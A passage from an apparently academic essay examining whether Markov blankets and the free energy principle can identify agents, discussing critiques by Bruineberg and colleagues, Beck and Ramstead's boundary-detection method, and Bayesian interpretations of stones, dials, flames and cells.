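Biehl's main objection is that the procedure doesn't define identity over time. If the links within one group weaken while those in another part of the soup strengthen, the top eight can suddenly become a completely different set of subsystems. The procedure would treat the two sets as one continuing entity. It also doesn't specify what happens when two blankets collide.

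Friston presented the soup as a proof of principle and acknowledged that a system can have "a multitude of partitions and Markov blankets". It is reasonable to pick one for a proof of principle and see how it behaves. To show that the soup itself contained a cell, he would have had to vary the number of internal subsystems, the window and the kinds of influence, and find much the same cluster each time.

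### The doctor's hammer

Even without a simulation to interpret, someone still has to choose the variables and the interior. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord respond, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg deliberately, and someone else can kick it. As a Bayesian network, with every arrow pointing down the page, this becomes:

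```
 doctor's intention    patient's intention
         |                     |
      hammer             motor command
            \             /
            spinal neurons      outside kick
                      \          /
                      leg movement
```

If we treat the patient's motor command as internal, its blanket consists of its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons) and the child's other parent (the hammer). This puts an object in the doctor's hand on the patient's boundary. The hammer is in the blanket for the same reason that the sprinkler was in the blanket of rain. If the spinal neurons are firing, learning that the hammer has just struck makes it less likely that the patient meant to kick.

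We might blame the choice of interior, but other choices have the same problem:

| What counts as internal | Markov blanket |
|---|---|
| Motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, outside kick |
| Patient's intention, motor command and spinal neurons | hammer, leg movement, outside kick |

When the spinal neurons are internal, the motor command moves from the interior to the boundary, which also includes the hammer. A defender would probably prefer the last row because it keeps the patient's nervous system together, though it isn't one of Bruineberg and colleagues' examples. But its blanket still includes two things that other people do to the patient.

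The rules of the free energy principle don't place the hammer outside the boundary. External states can't act directly on active ones, so if the motor command is treated as internal and the spinal neurons as active, the hammer can't be external, because it acts on those neurons.

It is also unclear which parts of the blanket are sensory. Bruineberg and colleagues collect several published definitions that disagree. Friston's 2013 paper counts a blanket state as sensory if external states influence it. The patient's intention has no parents in this network, so under that rule it is active. Later papers define sensory states as the parents of internal states, which makes the intention sensory and leaves the hammer unclassified. Bruineberg and colleagues also try two interiors in a larger network of twenty variables. Two of those variables represent things that someone has observed, and both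 are external whichever interior is used.

The boundary depends on how much detail the network includes. One could object that this network is too crude, because the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord. If we add these steps, the nerve signal replaces the hammer in the motor command's blanket, and that part of the boundary is back inside the patient. If we then add the synapse between the nerve and the spinal neurons, and then the ions that cross it, the boundary moves further inwards each time. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson's remark that there is always a cause even "closer" to the brain than whatever is next to the retina or fingertip.

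Scientists usually prefer the simplest model that accounts for their data to the most detailed one, and the data depend on their instruments. Data from a brain scanner that averages over blocks of tissue can't support a model of single neurons. Two laboratories could therefore place the boundary of the same system differently without either making a mistake.

Everyday objects have the same problem, since the surface that a designer would draw can be a blanket for some variables and not for others. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* identifies the blanket of a cup with its wall, rim and handle, arguing that all causal influence between interior and exterior must pass through them. If the interior is the space that holds the coffee, this is wrong for heat and steam, which also leave through the open top.

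### Blankets over histories

Some of the difficulty comes from defining the blanket at a single moment. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets* that such a blanket rules out memories that an animal's senses and muscles no longer reflect, such as a squirrel's memory of its buried nut.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, conclude that we rarely have a reason to expect a momentary blanket and often have a reason not to. They propose instead a "time-unrolled" blanket, which consists of the full history of the sensory and active states, as in the path version of the theory. To unroll a system, we give every variable a separate copy for each moment and draw arrows only from earlier copies to later ones. This removes the loops between organism and environment, so Pearl's rules for acyclic graphs apply again.

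This makes blankets much easier to justify, but also more numerous. In a long row of elements, for example, each might depend on itself and its two neighbours one step earlier. In the unrolled graph, each element at each moment then has a blanket of just ten others: three a step earlier, three a step later and four at the same moment. Histories therefore help us check whether a proposed boundary works, but not decide which boundary to propose.

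Rosas and colleagues remove one more choice by deriving the sensory and active variables from data. They begin with a record of two interacting parts, X and Y. Two histories of X go into the same group if they lead to the same predictions about Y's next state, whatever Y's own history is. The active variable is the group that X's history belongs to. The sensory variable is defined in the same way, by grouping Y's histories according to what they predict about X. Together, the two variables form the causal blanket.

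Suppose a cat may or may not have eaten and may or may not have slept. If a mouse's next move depends only on whether the cat has eaten, the cat's four possible histories fall into two groups, and "has eaten" is the active variable. That variable needn't correspond to anything on the cat's surface, so a causal blanket isn't a boundary in space.

Rosas and colleagues prove that any two interacting parts have exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labelling. They don't assume a steady state, and they allow the parts' behaviour to depend on the distant past. But the modeller must already have divided the world into those two parts, and that division is the boundary we wanted to find.

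A causal blanket can also miss much of the dependence between two parts of a system. Suppose X and Y each show a new random digit, 0 or 1, at every step, and always show the same one. The past doesn't help predict either digit, so the causal blanket is empty, even though X and Y share ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information at every step. Rosas and colleagues use this leftover dependence to measure how badly the description fits. When no dependence is left over, the two histories are independent given the blanket, so it is also a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense.

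They note that leftover dependence can arise just because the system was recorded too rarely. If two devices respond to each other within a second, a record with one entry a minute will show them changing together. The choice of time step therefore also affects the answer. They suggest using the measure to compare ways of dividing a system, but a low score can't be the only criterion, since two unrelated things score zero. They also say that their theory isn't yet explicitly connected to inference.

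### Letting the data assign the roles

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead try to infer the boundary itself. They say the definition of a Markov blanket is too broad to be useful alone, because every microscopic element has one at every moment. Earlier methods tied a blanket to a fixed set of elements, which doesn't suit things that move through a medium or exchange matter with it.

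They give every observed element a label at every moment: environment, boundary or object. The labels accompany a small set of large-scale variables that summarise what the environment, the boundary and the object are doing. Leaving out constants, the model is

x′ = Ax + noise
yᵢ = C(ωᵢ)x + noise

Here x is the list of large-scale variables and x′ is the same list one step later. The matrix A has zeros wherever the environment would act directly on the object, or the object on the environment. Element i has a measurement yᵢ and a current label ωᵢ, which determines whether the environment, boundary or object variables drive that measurement. An element's label can change over time, but it can't change from "environment" to "object" without first becoming "boundary".

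The program estimates the large-scale variables given the labels, then the labels given the variables, then the matrices, and repeats the cycle. Beck and Ramstead run the program at least ten times and keep the run with the highest evidence lower bound, which is variational free energy with its sign reversed. Free energy here is a score for the modeller's description, not for the object's beliefs. They say that papers on the principle usually describe things as minimising surprise, whereas here labelling something as an object minimises the *observer's* surprise.

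They tested the method on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball swings into a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end swings out. For the first three, it gave these labels:

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | moving balls | balls at the moment of collision | stationary balls |
| Newton's cradle, next most common | moving balls on one side | stationary balls | moving balls on the other side |
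| Burning fuse | zone where the fuse is burning | front and back of that zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | the point while it circles on one side | the point while it crosses over | the point while it circles on the other side |

An older method based on forces found one object in the cradle, centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. Beck and Ramstead's results are closer to what a person watching the toy would say. Both of their results are sensible, but they differ on whether a stationary ball is part of the environment or the boundary. In the most common result, the boundary contains no balls most of the time.

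The fuse is the most convincing case, because the labels followed the burning zone as it moved and no longer marked an object when the flame went out. In some runs, the burnt section was labelled as the object, but these runs had lower scores. The internal variable tracked how much heat the flame was releasing, and the environment's variable tracked the flame's position most closely.

The Lorenz system is a single moving point, so it can't have an inside and an outside at the same time. The labels describe phases of its motion. Beck and Ramstead interpret a change of label as one object changing its identity as it crosses a boundary. This is a reasonable use of the mathematics, but that boundary is very different from a membrane.

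The fourth system was a swarm of particles that forms something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the program used five: an initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The membrane therefore became a different object when it changed shape, whereas a biologist would normally say that the cell had kept its membrane. This bears on Biehl's question about identity over time, since the labels seem to correspond more closely to kinds of behaviour than to one thing that persists through changes.

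The user still has to specify a good deal. For the cell, Beck and Ramstead set the maximum number of objects and gave each boundary and each interior two dimensions. They also limited how many ways each large-scale variable could show up in the measurements, to encourage compact objects. For the fuse, they allowed four dimensions for each group and twelve such ways in total. The user also decides what to measure and how often, and accepts the assumption that the large-scale variables follow linear equations. Beck and Ramstead say the present version can't be relied on for prediction, because of this assumption and because the labels change independently of the large-scale variables. This is awkward for a method whose labels are supposed to be justified by making the world more predictable, but they expect to improve it.

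### When is a boundary the right one?

The knee-jerk network has no boundary until someone names an interior. This dependence is fairly mild. Given the variables, their probabilities and the interior, the smallest blanket follows mathematically, and there is only one if every combination of values is possible. Two researchers who make the same choices will then get the same answer. But "the patient has a Markov blanket" is an incomplete statement, because it doesn't specify the interior. If any system with a blanket is an agent, the motor command is one agent, the spinal neurons are another, and the two together are a third.

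In harder cases, several boundaries are equally good and no further evidence could decide between them. In a uniform medium, a patch shifted slightly to the left has just as good a blanket as the original. The equations for Newton's cradle treat object and environment alike, so exchanging the two labels leaves the fit unchanged, however long we watch. In such cases, the modeller's choice of one boundary, or of one side as the object, reflects no difference in the system.

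For the burning fuse, one boundary can come out best under Beck and Ramstead's criterion, which is parsimony, and the data could have favoured a different one. If two labellings start out equally probable and one has 3 nats more log evidence, it becomes about twenty times as probable as the other. More data can strengthen or reverse that judgement. The boundary still depends on what we measure and on the criterion, but so do most results in science.

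Beck and Ramstead accept that this criterion doesn't come from the free energy principle. They write that to model interesting things, we must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" and add a principle for choosing among blankets. They also deny that the labels have any special metaphysical significance.

However, parsimony selects useful objects, whether or not they are agents. Beck and Ramstead's example of a good label is "proton", because knowing that something is a proton makes its behaviour easier to predict. The same is true of "stone". If we know that a million grains belong to one stone, we can predict where they will all go when someone kicks it. A stone may therefore have a clearer boundary by this criterion than the cluster in Friston's soup.

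Their approach does suggest one way to treat stones differently. They describe a rigid body as having a boundary but no internal states, so an idealised stone would have nothing inside it that could infer anything. But this too depends on which variables we choose. If we record only positions, we can work out how the rest of the stone moves from how its surface moves. If we also record temperatures, the core has internal states of its own.

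## Do the blanket and the inference belong to the system or to its description?

Much of physics depends on a choice of variables, so cases like the stone are not enough to show that blankets exist only in models. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that Markov blankets are useful in models. They object, more specifically, that writers on the free energy principle move from a feature of a model to a part of the world without arguing for that step.

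### Contour lines and mountains

Bruineberg and colleagues compare a model to a map. Some marks on a map, such as those for rivers, stand for things a walker will come across, while contour lines help people use the map but are not there to be found on the hillside. A Markov blanket began as a device for working out which variables matter to a calculation, much like a contour line. Bruineberg and colleagues say that many authors now treat it as a part of the system being modelled, as if it were a river.

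The critics find both uses in a 2018 paper by Micah Allen and Friston. The paper first says that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket", which someone who regards blankets purely as tools could accept. On the next page, it says that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Here the blanket is the boundary itself. Other authors write that a blanket "induces" the independence of inside and outside. But a blanket can't cause this independence, because "blanket" is only a name for the variables that make the two sides independent once we know them. A membrane might cause it by keeping molecules apart. Allen has since sided with the critics. In a commentary on their article, he calls the misuse of formal concepts pervasive and includes some of his own work among the examples.

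Several defenders, including Friston, replied that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings. But Friston also wrote that the free energy principle uses blankets in an ontological sense, to say what exists. Bruineberg and colleagues answered that the two are different. A Pearl blanket is only a statement of conditional independence, whereas a Friston blanket also requires a steady state and a particular pattern of missing influences.

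They are right that the requirements differ, since some systems have the independence without the missing influences. But the missing influences are zeros in someone's equations of motion, so they belong to a model as much as the independence does. The independence can also be tested in a real system. Once we have chosen which temperatures to measure in a stone, measurements could show that they are not conditionally independent. The names "Pearl blanket" and "Friston blanket" therefore combine two questions: what conditions a blanket must meet, and whether a claim about it concerns the model or the thing modelled. In a 2020 draft, Bruineberg and colleagues paired the answers, writing of "instrumental Pearl blankets and realist Friston blankets". But in their reply to the commentaries, they say that someone can use Friston blankets purely as tools, or use Pearl blankets to look for real features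 of the world.

### Inference with a model and within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues also distinguish two research programmes. In one, "inference with a model", an organism or a scientist uses a model to work out something hidden. Their example is a study of vision by Parr and others, who recorded people's eye movements and the magnetic fields of their brains. The researchers wrote down several generative models that the viewer's brain might be using and looked for the one that best predicted the recordings without needless complexity. Such a study involves the scene, the viewer's model of the scene, and the researchers' model of the viewer. Any blankets in these models simplify calculations, and they needn't correspond to the surface of the eye or the skin.

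In "inference within a model", the scientist starts with a network that represents an organism and its environment together, and looks for the boundary inside that network, as Friston did in his simulated soup. Here the organism is a model rather than a user of one, and the scientist only watches it infer. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to this as an exercise. Researchers have long used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, to make ideas such as self-maintenance precise, without claiming that the grid shows where real organisms end. Ramstead and others went much further in 2019, when they called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological" and said that they were "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

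One of the three ways to understand such a claim is literally, as saying that the world itself is a network of blankets within blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the mathematics can't establish this, because the argument assumes it from the start.

A realist holds that the network represents the world and that its blankets correspond to real boundaries. The realist therefore needs a reason to trust one network over others that put the boundary elsewhere, but scientists choose networks partly to suit their data and questions. A realist could count a blanket as real only if its system minimises free energy. But this would exclude very little, because researchers have described even steam governors, the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions as minimising free energy.

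An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world as such a network. Bruineberg and colleagues find this position the least problematic and the least interesting.

To an instrumentalist, "this stone has a Markov blanket" means that a certain kind of network usefully describes the stone. It would be odd to infer from this that the stone is an agent. The overbreadth charge therefore threatens only people who think that the blanket, or the inference attributed to what lies inside it, really exists.

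### Realist replies

Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, argue that it is legitimate to attribute a mathematical structure to a physical thing. They hold that a theory represents the world when relations among its symbols mimic relations among things, whether the symbols are made of ink or "bits of pasta". An organism may therefore really have a certain pattern of conditional independence, and whether it does is an empirical question. They also dispute the comparison with maps, because walkers do experience what contour lines represent when they find the ground steeper where the lines are closer together. Scientists choose among networks according to their interests, but Kiefer and Hohwy think this shows only that there are many patterns of dependence, all of which may be real.

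This is a good answer to the general charge of confusing a map with its territory, but contour lines also show its limits. Every point on the 200-metre line really is at 200 metres, but the hill may have no special feature at that height, and a map with a line every 15 metres would have no line there. A cliff, however, would show up on any reasonably detailed map. People who use blankets to say where an organism ends need boundaries that are more like cliffs, but a set of variables can meet the definition of a blanket and be no more special than the 200-metre line.

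Kiefer and Hohwy concede much of this. They say we can distinguish organisms from their environments "well enough without" the free energy principle. They find the principle interesting because it describes how systems maintain their boundaries, "however initially identified". That position is reasonable, but someone who holds it can't also use the blanket to identify which things are agents.

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend realism in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle* (2022). They say it is a fallacy to conclude that a model is only a tool because its properties don't correspond literally to those of its target. A model that treats gas molecules as hard little balls may be right about what causes pressure, even though molecules aren't balls. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that they never ruled out this moderate realism. They object that it needs a stable and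 non-arbitrary way of matching the model to the organism, which researchers had so far taken for granted in toy examples. Beck and Ramstead later tried to provide one with their method for labelling objects, although its criterion comes from outside the free energy principle.

In another commentary, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz suggest that whether a blanket is a tool or a real boundary is a matter of degree. A researcher can begin with a blanket as a convenient device and then add detail, such as the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane. Each addition makes the model more specific about mechanisms. Bruineberg and colleagues had suggested that added assumptions might provide all the interesting explanation. Seth and colleagues regard the additions as part of the explanation, with the blanket specifying the part that concerns boundaries. A researcher could test this in a particular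 case by removing the requirement of conditional independence from the finished model and seeing whether any predictions change. If the chemistry of the membrane predicts just as much without that requirement, the blanket contributes nothing to the model.

Bruineberg and colleagues consider the instrumentalist project of using blankets as a guide to real boundaries viable but uninteresting. Facchin (2022), in *There is no “inference within a model”*, thinks it would be very interesting if it were viable, but that it is circular, because one must identify a target variable before one can find its blanket. The circularity isn't quite as strict as he suggests, because Beck and Ramstead's program chooses an interior and a boundary together, though its score then determines what the system is.

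Facchin also doubts that either kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the brain, for example into a notebook that someone relies on to remember things. Some philosophers define "internal" as whatever lies inside the blanket, and also use the blanket to identify everything that makes up the mind. Together, these guarantee that everything mental is internal. But the dispute is partly factual, since it depends on whether something outside the brain can do what part of the brain does. Similarly, if "agent" just means "system with a blanket", calling a stone an agent tells us only that it has a blanket.

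Bruineberg and colleagues' article drew 35 commentaries, in which supporters of the free energy principle disagreed about what a blanket is. Ramstead, who had called the claims "ontological" in 2019, now argued for instrumentalism, while Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, who had co-written similar papers with him, argued for realism.

### Can a principle that nothing could refute be useful?

In *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), the philosopher Mel Andrews agrees with Friston and colleagues that the free energy principle can't be falsified, and argues that it is a mistake to demand that it should be. Andrews distinguishes a model's structure, which is its mathematics, from its construal, which is what scientists take the mathematics to stand for. The same equation can describe a weight on a spring and a current in a circuit. An experiment might show that the equation describes a particular circuit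 badly, but it couldn't refute the equation. Andrews regards the free energy principle as such a structure. In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Andrews adds that researchers need further assumptions to get a testable hypothesis from the principle.

If this is right, critics can't fault the principle for being impossible to refute. But Pearson's point about his chemical spots then applies to brains as well. Defenders can't use the fact that the description fits a brain as evidence that the brain performs inference, because the description would fit with or without inference.

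In *Living Models or Life Modelled?* (2021), Thomas van Es argues that the models belong to scientists and not to the organisms they study. If every system that varied with its surroundings had a model of them, he says, models would be so common that the word would become trivial. He adds that even if an organism implements the mathematics, its states merely vary with the outside world and don't represent it. Kiefer and Hohwy would reject this last step, because they think representation consists in a structural similarity that the organism can exploit. The free energy principle can't settle this disagreement, which is about what representation is.

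Whether the principle is useful therefore depends on the models built with it. In the study of vision, the recordings could have favoured any of the candidate models, so any of them could have been rejected. But if all the candidates are active inference models, the comparison can only find the best of that family. Suppose the best has a log evidence of −210 nats and the worst −230. If a model from a rival theory scored −205, the data would favour it over the best active inference model by a factor of about 150, despite the 20-nat gap within the family. Bruineberg and colleagues say that active inference should be compared with rivals such as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to gain reward. They note that much of the work on active inference makes no use of Friston blankets.

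Allen doubts that researchers take such risks often enough. He says that many papers change the parameters of an existing simulation and present the result as a new model of emotion or bodily sensation, without fitting it to data. In some experiments, researchers manipulate attention, find some effect, and interpret it as evidence that the brain adjusts the precision of its predictions, though almost any psychological theory could explain such an effect. These are criticisms of how people use the framework, which can't itself be false, just as a programming language can't.

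### What a consistent Bayesian interpretation requires

Wanja Wiese, who has written several papers with Friston, argues in his commentary that most philosophical uses of the principle don't depend on the blanket. Nearly every theory of the mind assumes some boundary between a system and its environment. He thinks the fruitful idea is that one can describe internal states in two ways, as physical states that change over time and as beliefs that change with them. If so, we need to know when we can legitimately describe a physical state as a belief.

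Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor proposed a condition in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). In the simplest case, a machine receives one input at a time, and its present state y and the input s determine its next state, f(y, s). To interpret the machine as reasoning, we supply a set of hypotheses h, the probability P(s | h) of each input under each hypothesis, and a rule that assigns a belief q_y(h) to every state y. The interpretation is consistent if

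q_f(y,s)(h) = P(s | h) · q_y(h) / Σₖ P(s | k) · q_y(k)

for every state and every input that the belief treats as possible. The right-hand side is Bayes' theorem. The condition therefore says that we get the same answer whether we let the machine change state and then read off its belief, or read off its belief first and then update it ourselves.

A dial that moves one notch up for heads and one notch down for tails can meet this condition. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a coin favours heads or favours tails, in either case by two to one. Let notch n stand for odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the coin favours heads. At notch 2 the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the next toss is heads, Bayes' theorem doubles the odds to 8 to 1, and the dial moves to notch 3, which stands for exactly those odds.

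Now suppose that the dial has a stop at notch 3. After another head, the odds should be 16 to 1, but the dial stays at notch 3, which stands for 8 to 1. The interpretation fails, and the only assignment of odds that would work for these two hypotheses is one in which the belief never changes. A small physical difference can therefore rule out an interpretation, which is a good reason to think that we can learn something about the machine from the condition.

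However, every machine has trivial consistent interpretations. If we supply only one hypothesis, every state stands for complete certainty in it, and no input can change that belief. Bayes' theorem then holds automatically, for the dial with a stop or any other object. If the hidden state of the world can change over time, there is a less obvious trivial interpretation. We can imagine that the machine has a hidden twin, which starts in the same state and responds to each input in the same way. The machine's state then stands for certainty about its twin's state, and this belief is always correct. The beliefs change as the machine does, but the interpretation only repeats the description of the machine.

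The same machine also has many non-trivial interpretations. The dial without a stop works equally well if the coins are biased by three to one. Notch 2 then stands for odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8. We can't tell from the dial's movements which of these it "believes".

Even a stone can have a non-trivial interpretation. Suppose that once a minute, the temperature of an idealised stone's core moves exactly halfway to that of its surface. We can interpret each surface temperature as a noisy reading of a hidden temperature that drifts at random. Let the noise in each reading have a variance of 1 and the drift in each minute a variance of 0.5, and let the core's temperature stand for the mean of a Gaussian belief about the hidden temperature, with a variance of 0.5. If the core is at 10 degrees, the drift raises the variance of the belief to 1 by the next reading, which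 makes the belief and the reading equally reliable. If that reading is 14 degrees, Bayes' theorem puts the new estimate halfway between them, at 12 degrees, with a variance of 0.5 again. The core also moves to 12 degrees, and it matches the estimate exactly at every step. In the earlier example, the match with the posterior held only for the core's average temperature.

Consistency also doesn't depend on where the inputs really come from, so the machine's model can be wrong, unlike the steady-state density that serves as the model in the free energy principle. Even if the coin is fair, the dial will occasionally reach notch 6, which stands for odds of 64 to 1 in favour of a bias that doesn't exist. A model that can be wrong is closer to what we ordinarily mean by a belief, since beliefs can be false. But it also means that meeting the condition is no evidence that the stone's core tracks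 anything real.

An interpretation is more informative if the beliefs it attributes change, if they are about something other than a relabelled copy of the machine, and if it would have failed if the machine had worked slightly differently. The interpretation of the stone passes all three tests, at least in this idealised form. But it adds nothing to the rule that the core moves halfway to the surface temperature, because we chose the variances of the noise and the drift to reproduce that rule.

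### Three claims about inference

People who say that a system "performs inference" may mean that one can *describe* it as inferring, that this description *predicts* its behaviour better than a plain physical one, or that the system *computes* the inference. The stone example shows that a system needs very little to be describable as inferring.

A complete physical description would predict everything that any other description could, so a fair test compares the inferential description with a physical one based on the same information. Suppose an animal uses a series of noisy cues to decide where to search for food, and each new cue moves its search halfway towards the place the cue indicates. So far, it resembles the stone. An experimenter then raises the variance of the noise in the cues from 1 to 4 and gives the animal time to notice. Someone who has recorded only that the animal moves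 halfway will expect it to continue. Someone who describes it as a good Bayesian, with the same assumptions about drift as before, will expect each cue to move the search only about 30 per cent of the way. If the animal does this, the inferential description has made a successful new prediction. The stone would go on moving halfway, because heat conduction does not depend on how reliable a reading is.

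Seth, Korbak and Tschantz ask for this kind of prediction before saying that a system has a model. A defender who replied that the stone has a fixed belief about the noise, which is now false, would only be restating whatever the stone did.

Successful prediction doesn't show that the animal computes anything. It might estimate how variable the cues are and adjust its search to match, or it might have inherited a reflex that produces the right adjustment in the conditions its ancestors met. In their commentary, Donald Spector and Daniel Graham note that a gas can have the same large-scale behaviour whether one models it with colliding molecules or with a standard algorithm that makes random changes and accepts or rejects them. Someone who knew only thermodynamics couldn't deduce Newton's laws from it. Similarly, a free energy description that fits an animal's behaviour doesn't reveal what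 its neurons are doing. To show that the animal computes the inference, researchers would have to find internal states that carry the quantities in the calculation, such as the estimated noise, and show that altering those states changes the behaviour as the calculation requires.

Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett suggest a similar way to make Markov blankets testable. They propose that some animals build a "cognitive blanket", a representation of what they can and can't control. Such an animal should sometimes act just to find out what its actions change. There is some evidence that people do this when judging how much control they have, but random variation in their decisions could produce the same behaviour. Yon and Corlett therefore suggest testing whether people explore more when they are uncertain about the effects of their actions. They add that scientists may be able to model a simple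 creature with Pearl blankets even if it has no cognitive blanket and relies on learned associations.

The authors discussed so far require different things, and some of them write about having a model or representing the world, not directly about agency:

| View | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Kirchhoff and colleagues on the "rudimentary agent" | A blanket, and so a description of the system as inferring |
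| Seth, Korbak and Tschantz on *having* a model | New, testable predictions |
| Kiefer and Hohwy on representing the world | An internal structure that resembles the world and that the organism can exploit |
| Van Es and Kirchhoff on the autonomy of organisms | Processes that sustain one another, which a description as inference doesn't guarantee |
| Andrews on the free energy principle | Nothing that the principle itself can settle, without further assumptions |

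The overbreadth charge succeeds against the first of these views because descriptions are easy to supply. It is much weaker against a view that requires new predictions or an actual computation, since a stone meets neither requirement. But even computing an inference isn't enough for agency as we ordinarily understand it. A program can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of rain from barometer readings without acting on the result.

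## Must an agent have a Markov blanket?

Every agent might need a Markov blanket, even though having one isn't enough to make something an agent. This sounds reasonable, because nothing can act on its surroundings unless it differs from them in some way. A single agent without a blanket would refute the claim. A candle flame is the standard example of a thing without a blanket, but nobody regards it as an agent. However, the reason Friston gave for excluding the flame seems to exclude living cells too.

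### Flames and cells

In his 2013 paper, Friston said the dependencies among a blanket's states must change slowly compared with the states themselves. He thought the surface of a cell could meet this condition but a flame couldn't, because gas constantly streams off it.

Cells also replace what they are made of. In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) explains that a cell constantly takes in pieces of its membrane and replaces them. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* uses this process to move, and turns over its whole membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes. If turnover takes ten minutes and the cell is equally likely to take in any part at any moment, only about 0.25 per cent of the membrane stays in place for an hour. Many enzymes inside a cell also have much shorter lives than the cell.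 Nave concludes that "cells are much more like candle flames than they are like pendulums".

A defender can fairly reply that a membrane that turns over in minutes is practically fixed during a process that takes a hundredth of a second. But the free energy principle is meant to explain how a cell lasts for hours or days, and over that time no fixed set of molecules forms its boundary.

The defender could instead choose variables that persist when molecules are replaced, as Sakthivadivel does when he describes a cell by slowly changing properties such as its shape. But flames have such variables too. We could record the temperature, composition and flow of the gas at fixed points in a shell around the flame, however fast the gas moved through them. We would have to measure how well such a shell separates the flame from the room. The method in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic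 Physics Discovery* already gives a burning fuse a boundary that moves with the fire.

Neither the flame nor the cell has a lasting blanket if we follow individual molecules, but both may have one if we follow larger-scale variables. The cell's blanket may last longer or leak less, but these are differences of degree. Nave adds that a realist about blankets must explain how to pick out an organism's organisation while its matter comes and goes before anyone can test which parts are independent of which. By that point, she thinks, it isn't clear what the blanket contributes except a way to apply the free energy principle.

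### The Markov blanket trick

The claim that everything of interest has a blanket also came under attack from Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*. They deny that the free energy principle is a general principle, and one strand of their case goes roughly like this:

1. If the principle applies to everything of interest, then everything of interest has a Markov blanket.
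2. Some interesting systems have no Markov blanket.
3. So the principle doesn't apply to everything of interest.

The "trick" in their title refers to a different complaint. Raja and colleagues say that the principle just uses the blanket formalism to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. A modeller takes some ordinary dynamics, draws a blanket, and can then describe the states on one side as inferring those on the other. The talk of inference comes from drawing the blanket, and the modeller has discovered nothing new about the dynamics.

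An invented example shows that this can take little more than writing down a number. Suppose that ice cream sales in a town and the number of people on a nearby beach have a correlation of 0.5, because both depend on the weather, and that each is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A shopkeeper records the sales exactly in a ledger. Once we know what is in the ledger, we learn nothing more about the beach from the sales, so the ledger is a Markov blanket between the two. If it shows sales of 2, the expected sales are 2 and the expected crowd is 1. The synchronisation map is therefore multiplication by a half, and the sales represent the correct posterior over the crowd, a Gaussian with a variance of 0.75.

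Defenders would reject the ledger example because the principle also requires sparse coupling, and the weather acts on sales directly, without going through the ledger. This is a good reason, but it means that someone must establish which influences exist before the blanket can support any conclusion about inference.

The two complaints are compatible if the first assumes a strict definition of a blanket and the second a loose one. With a single definition they seem to conflict, because if a modeller can always supply a blanket, no system lacks one.

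Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action and doesn't explain them. The steady-state version of the theory gives some support to this. Suppose one animal finds food on nine days out of ten, while another finds it on one day out of ten and only just survives. If we consider only whether the animal eats, each animal's usual outcome has a surprise of 0.11 nats and its rare outcome 2.30, so the second animal is more surprised by food than by hunger. Each keeps its average surprise low by going on as usual. This describes the first animal's success without explaining it, and makes the second animal's failure look like a preference. Engineers avoid the problem by writing an agent's preferences into its model separately, but then they supply the standard of success themselves.

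### Rejecting a premise

In his reply, Ramstead calls the argument about scope valid, meaning that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but he rejects the second premise. His title, *One person's modus ponens*, alludes to a philosophers' saying about how two people can agree that if P is true, so is Q, yet one accepts Q because she believes P while the other rejects P because he doesn't believe Q. Here both sides agree that a fully general principle needs blankets everywhere.

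To avoid circularity, Ramstead needs a reason to believe in these blankets that doesn't rely on the free energy principle. He relies mainly on Sakthivadivel's theorem about weak blankets. The theorem supports his case less than he suggests, because it leaves open how much the inside and outside still depend on each other.

Even if the reply succeeds, it does little to support the idea that agents need blankets. If every large system has a blanket in the relevant sense, then every large agent has one, but this no more explains agency than the fact that every agent has a temperature. The reply also strengthens the complaint about the "trick", because finding a blanket is less informative when blankets are easy to find.

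### Lives that never settle

Enactivists have a deeper objection, which concerns the steady state as much as the blanket. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains it clearly, though the paper defends the free energy principle against it. According to Ezequiel Di Paolo and other enactivists, organisms have histories in which they move unpredictably into new kinds of order. Embryos develop, caterpillars turn into butterflies, species form symbioses, and people learn skills that change what they can do next. In a system in a steady state, by contrast, the effects of the past eventually disappear.

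The last point is true of an ergodic system, though the forgetting can take a very long time. Suppose someone has two possible habits and switches between them at random, on average once every 1,000 days. After 100 days, the chance that they have the habit they started with is about 91 per cent. After 5,000 days it is 50.002 per cent, so the starting habit is almost no help in guessing the present one. A steady state is therefore compatible with long-lasting memory, but not with acquiring a third habit that was never among the possibilities.

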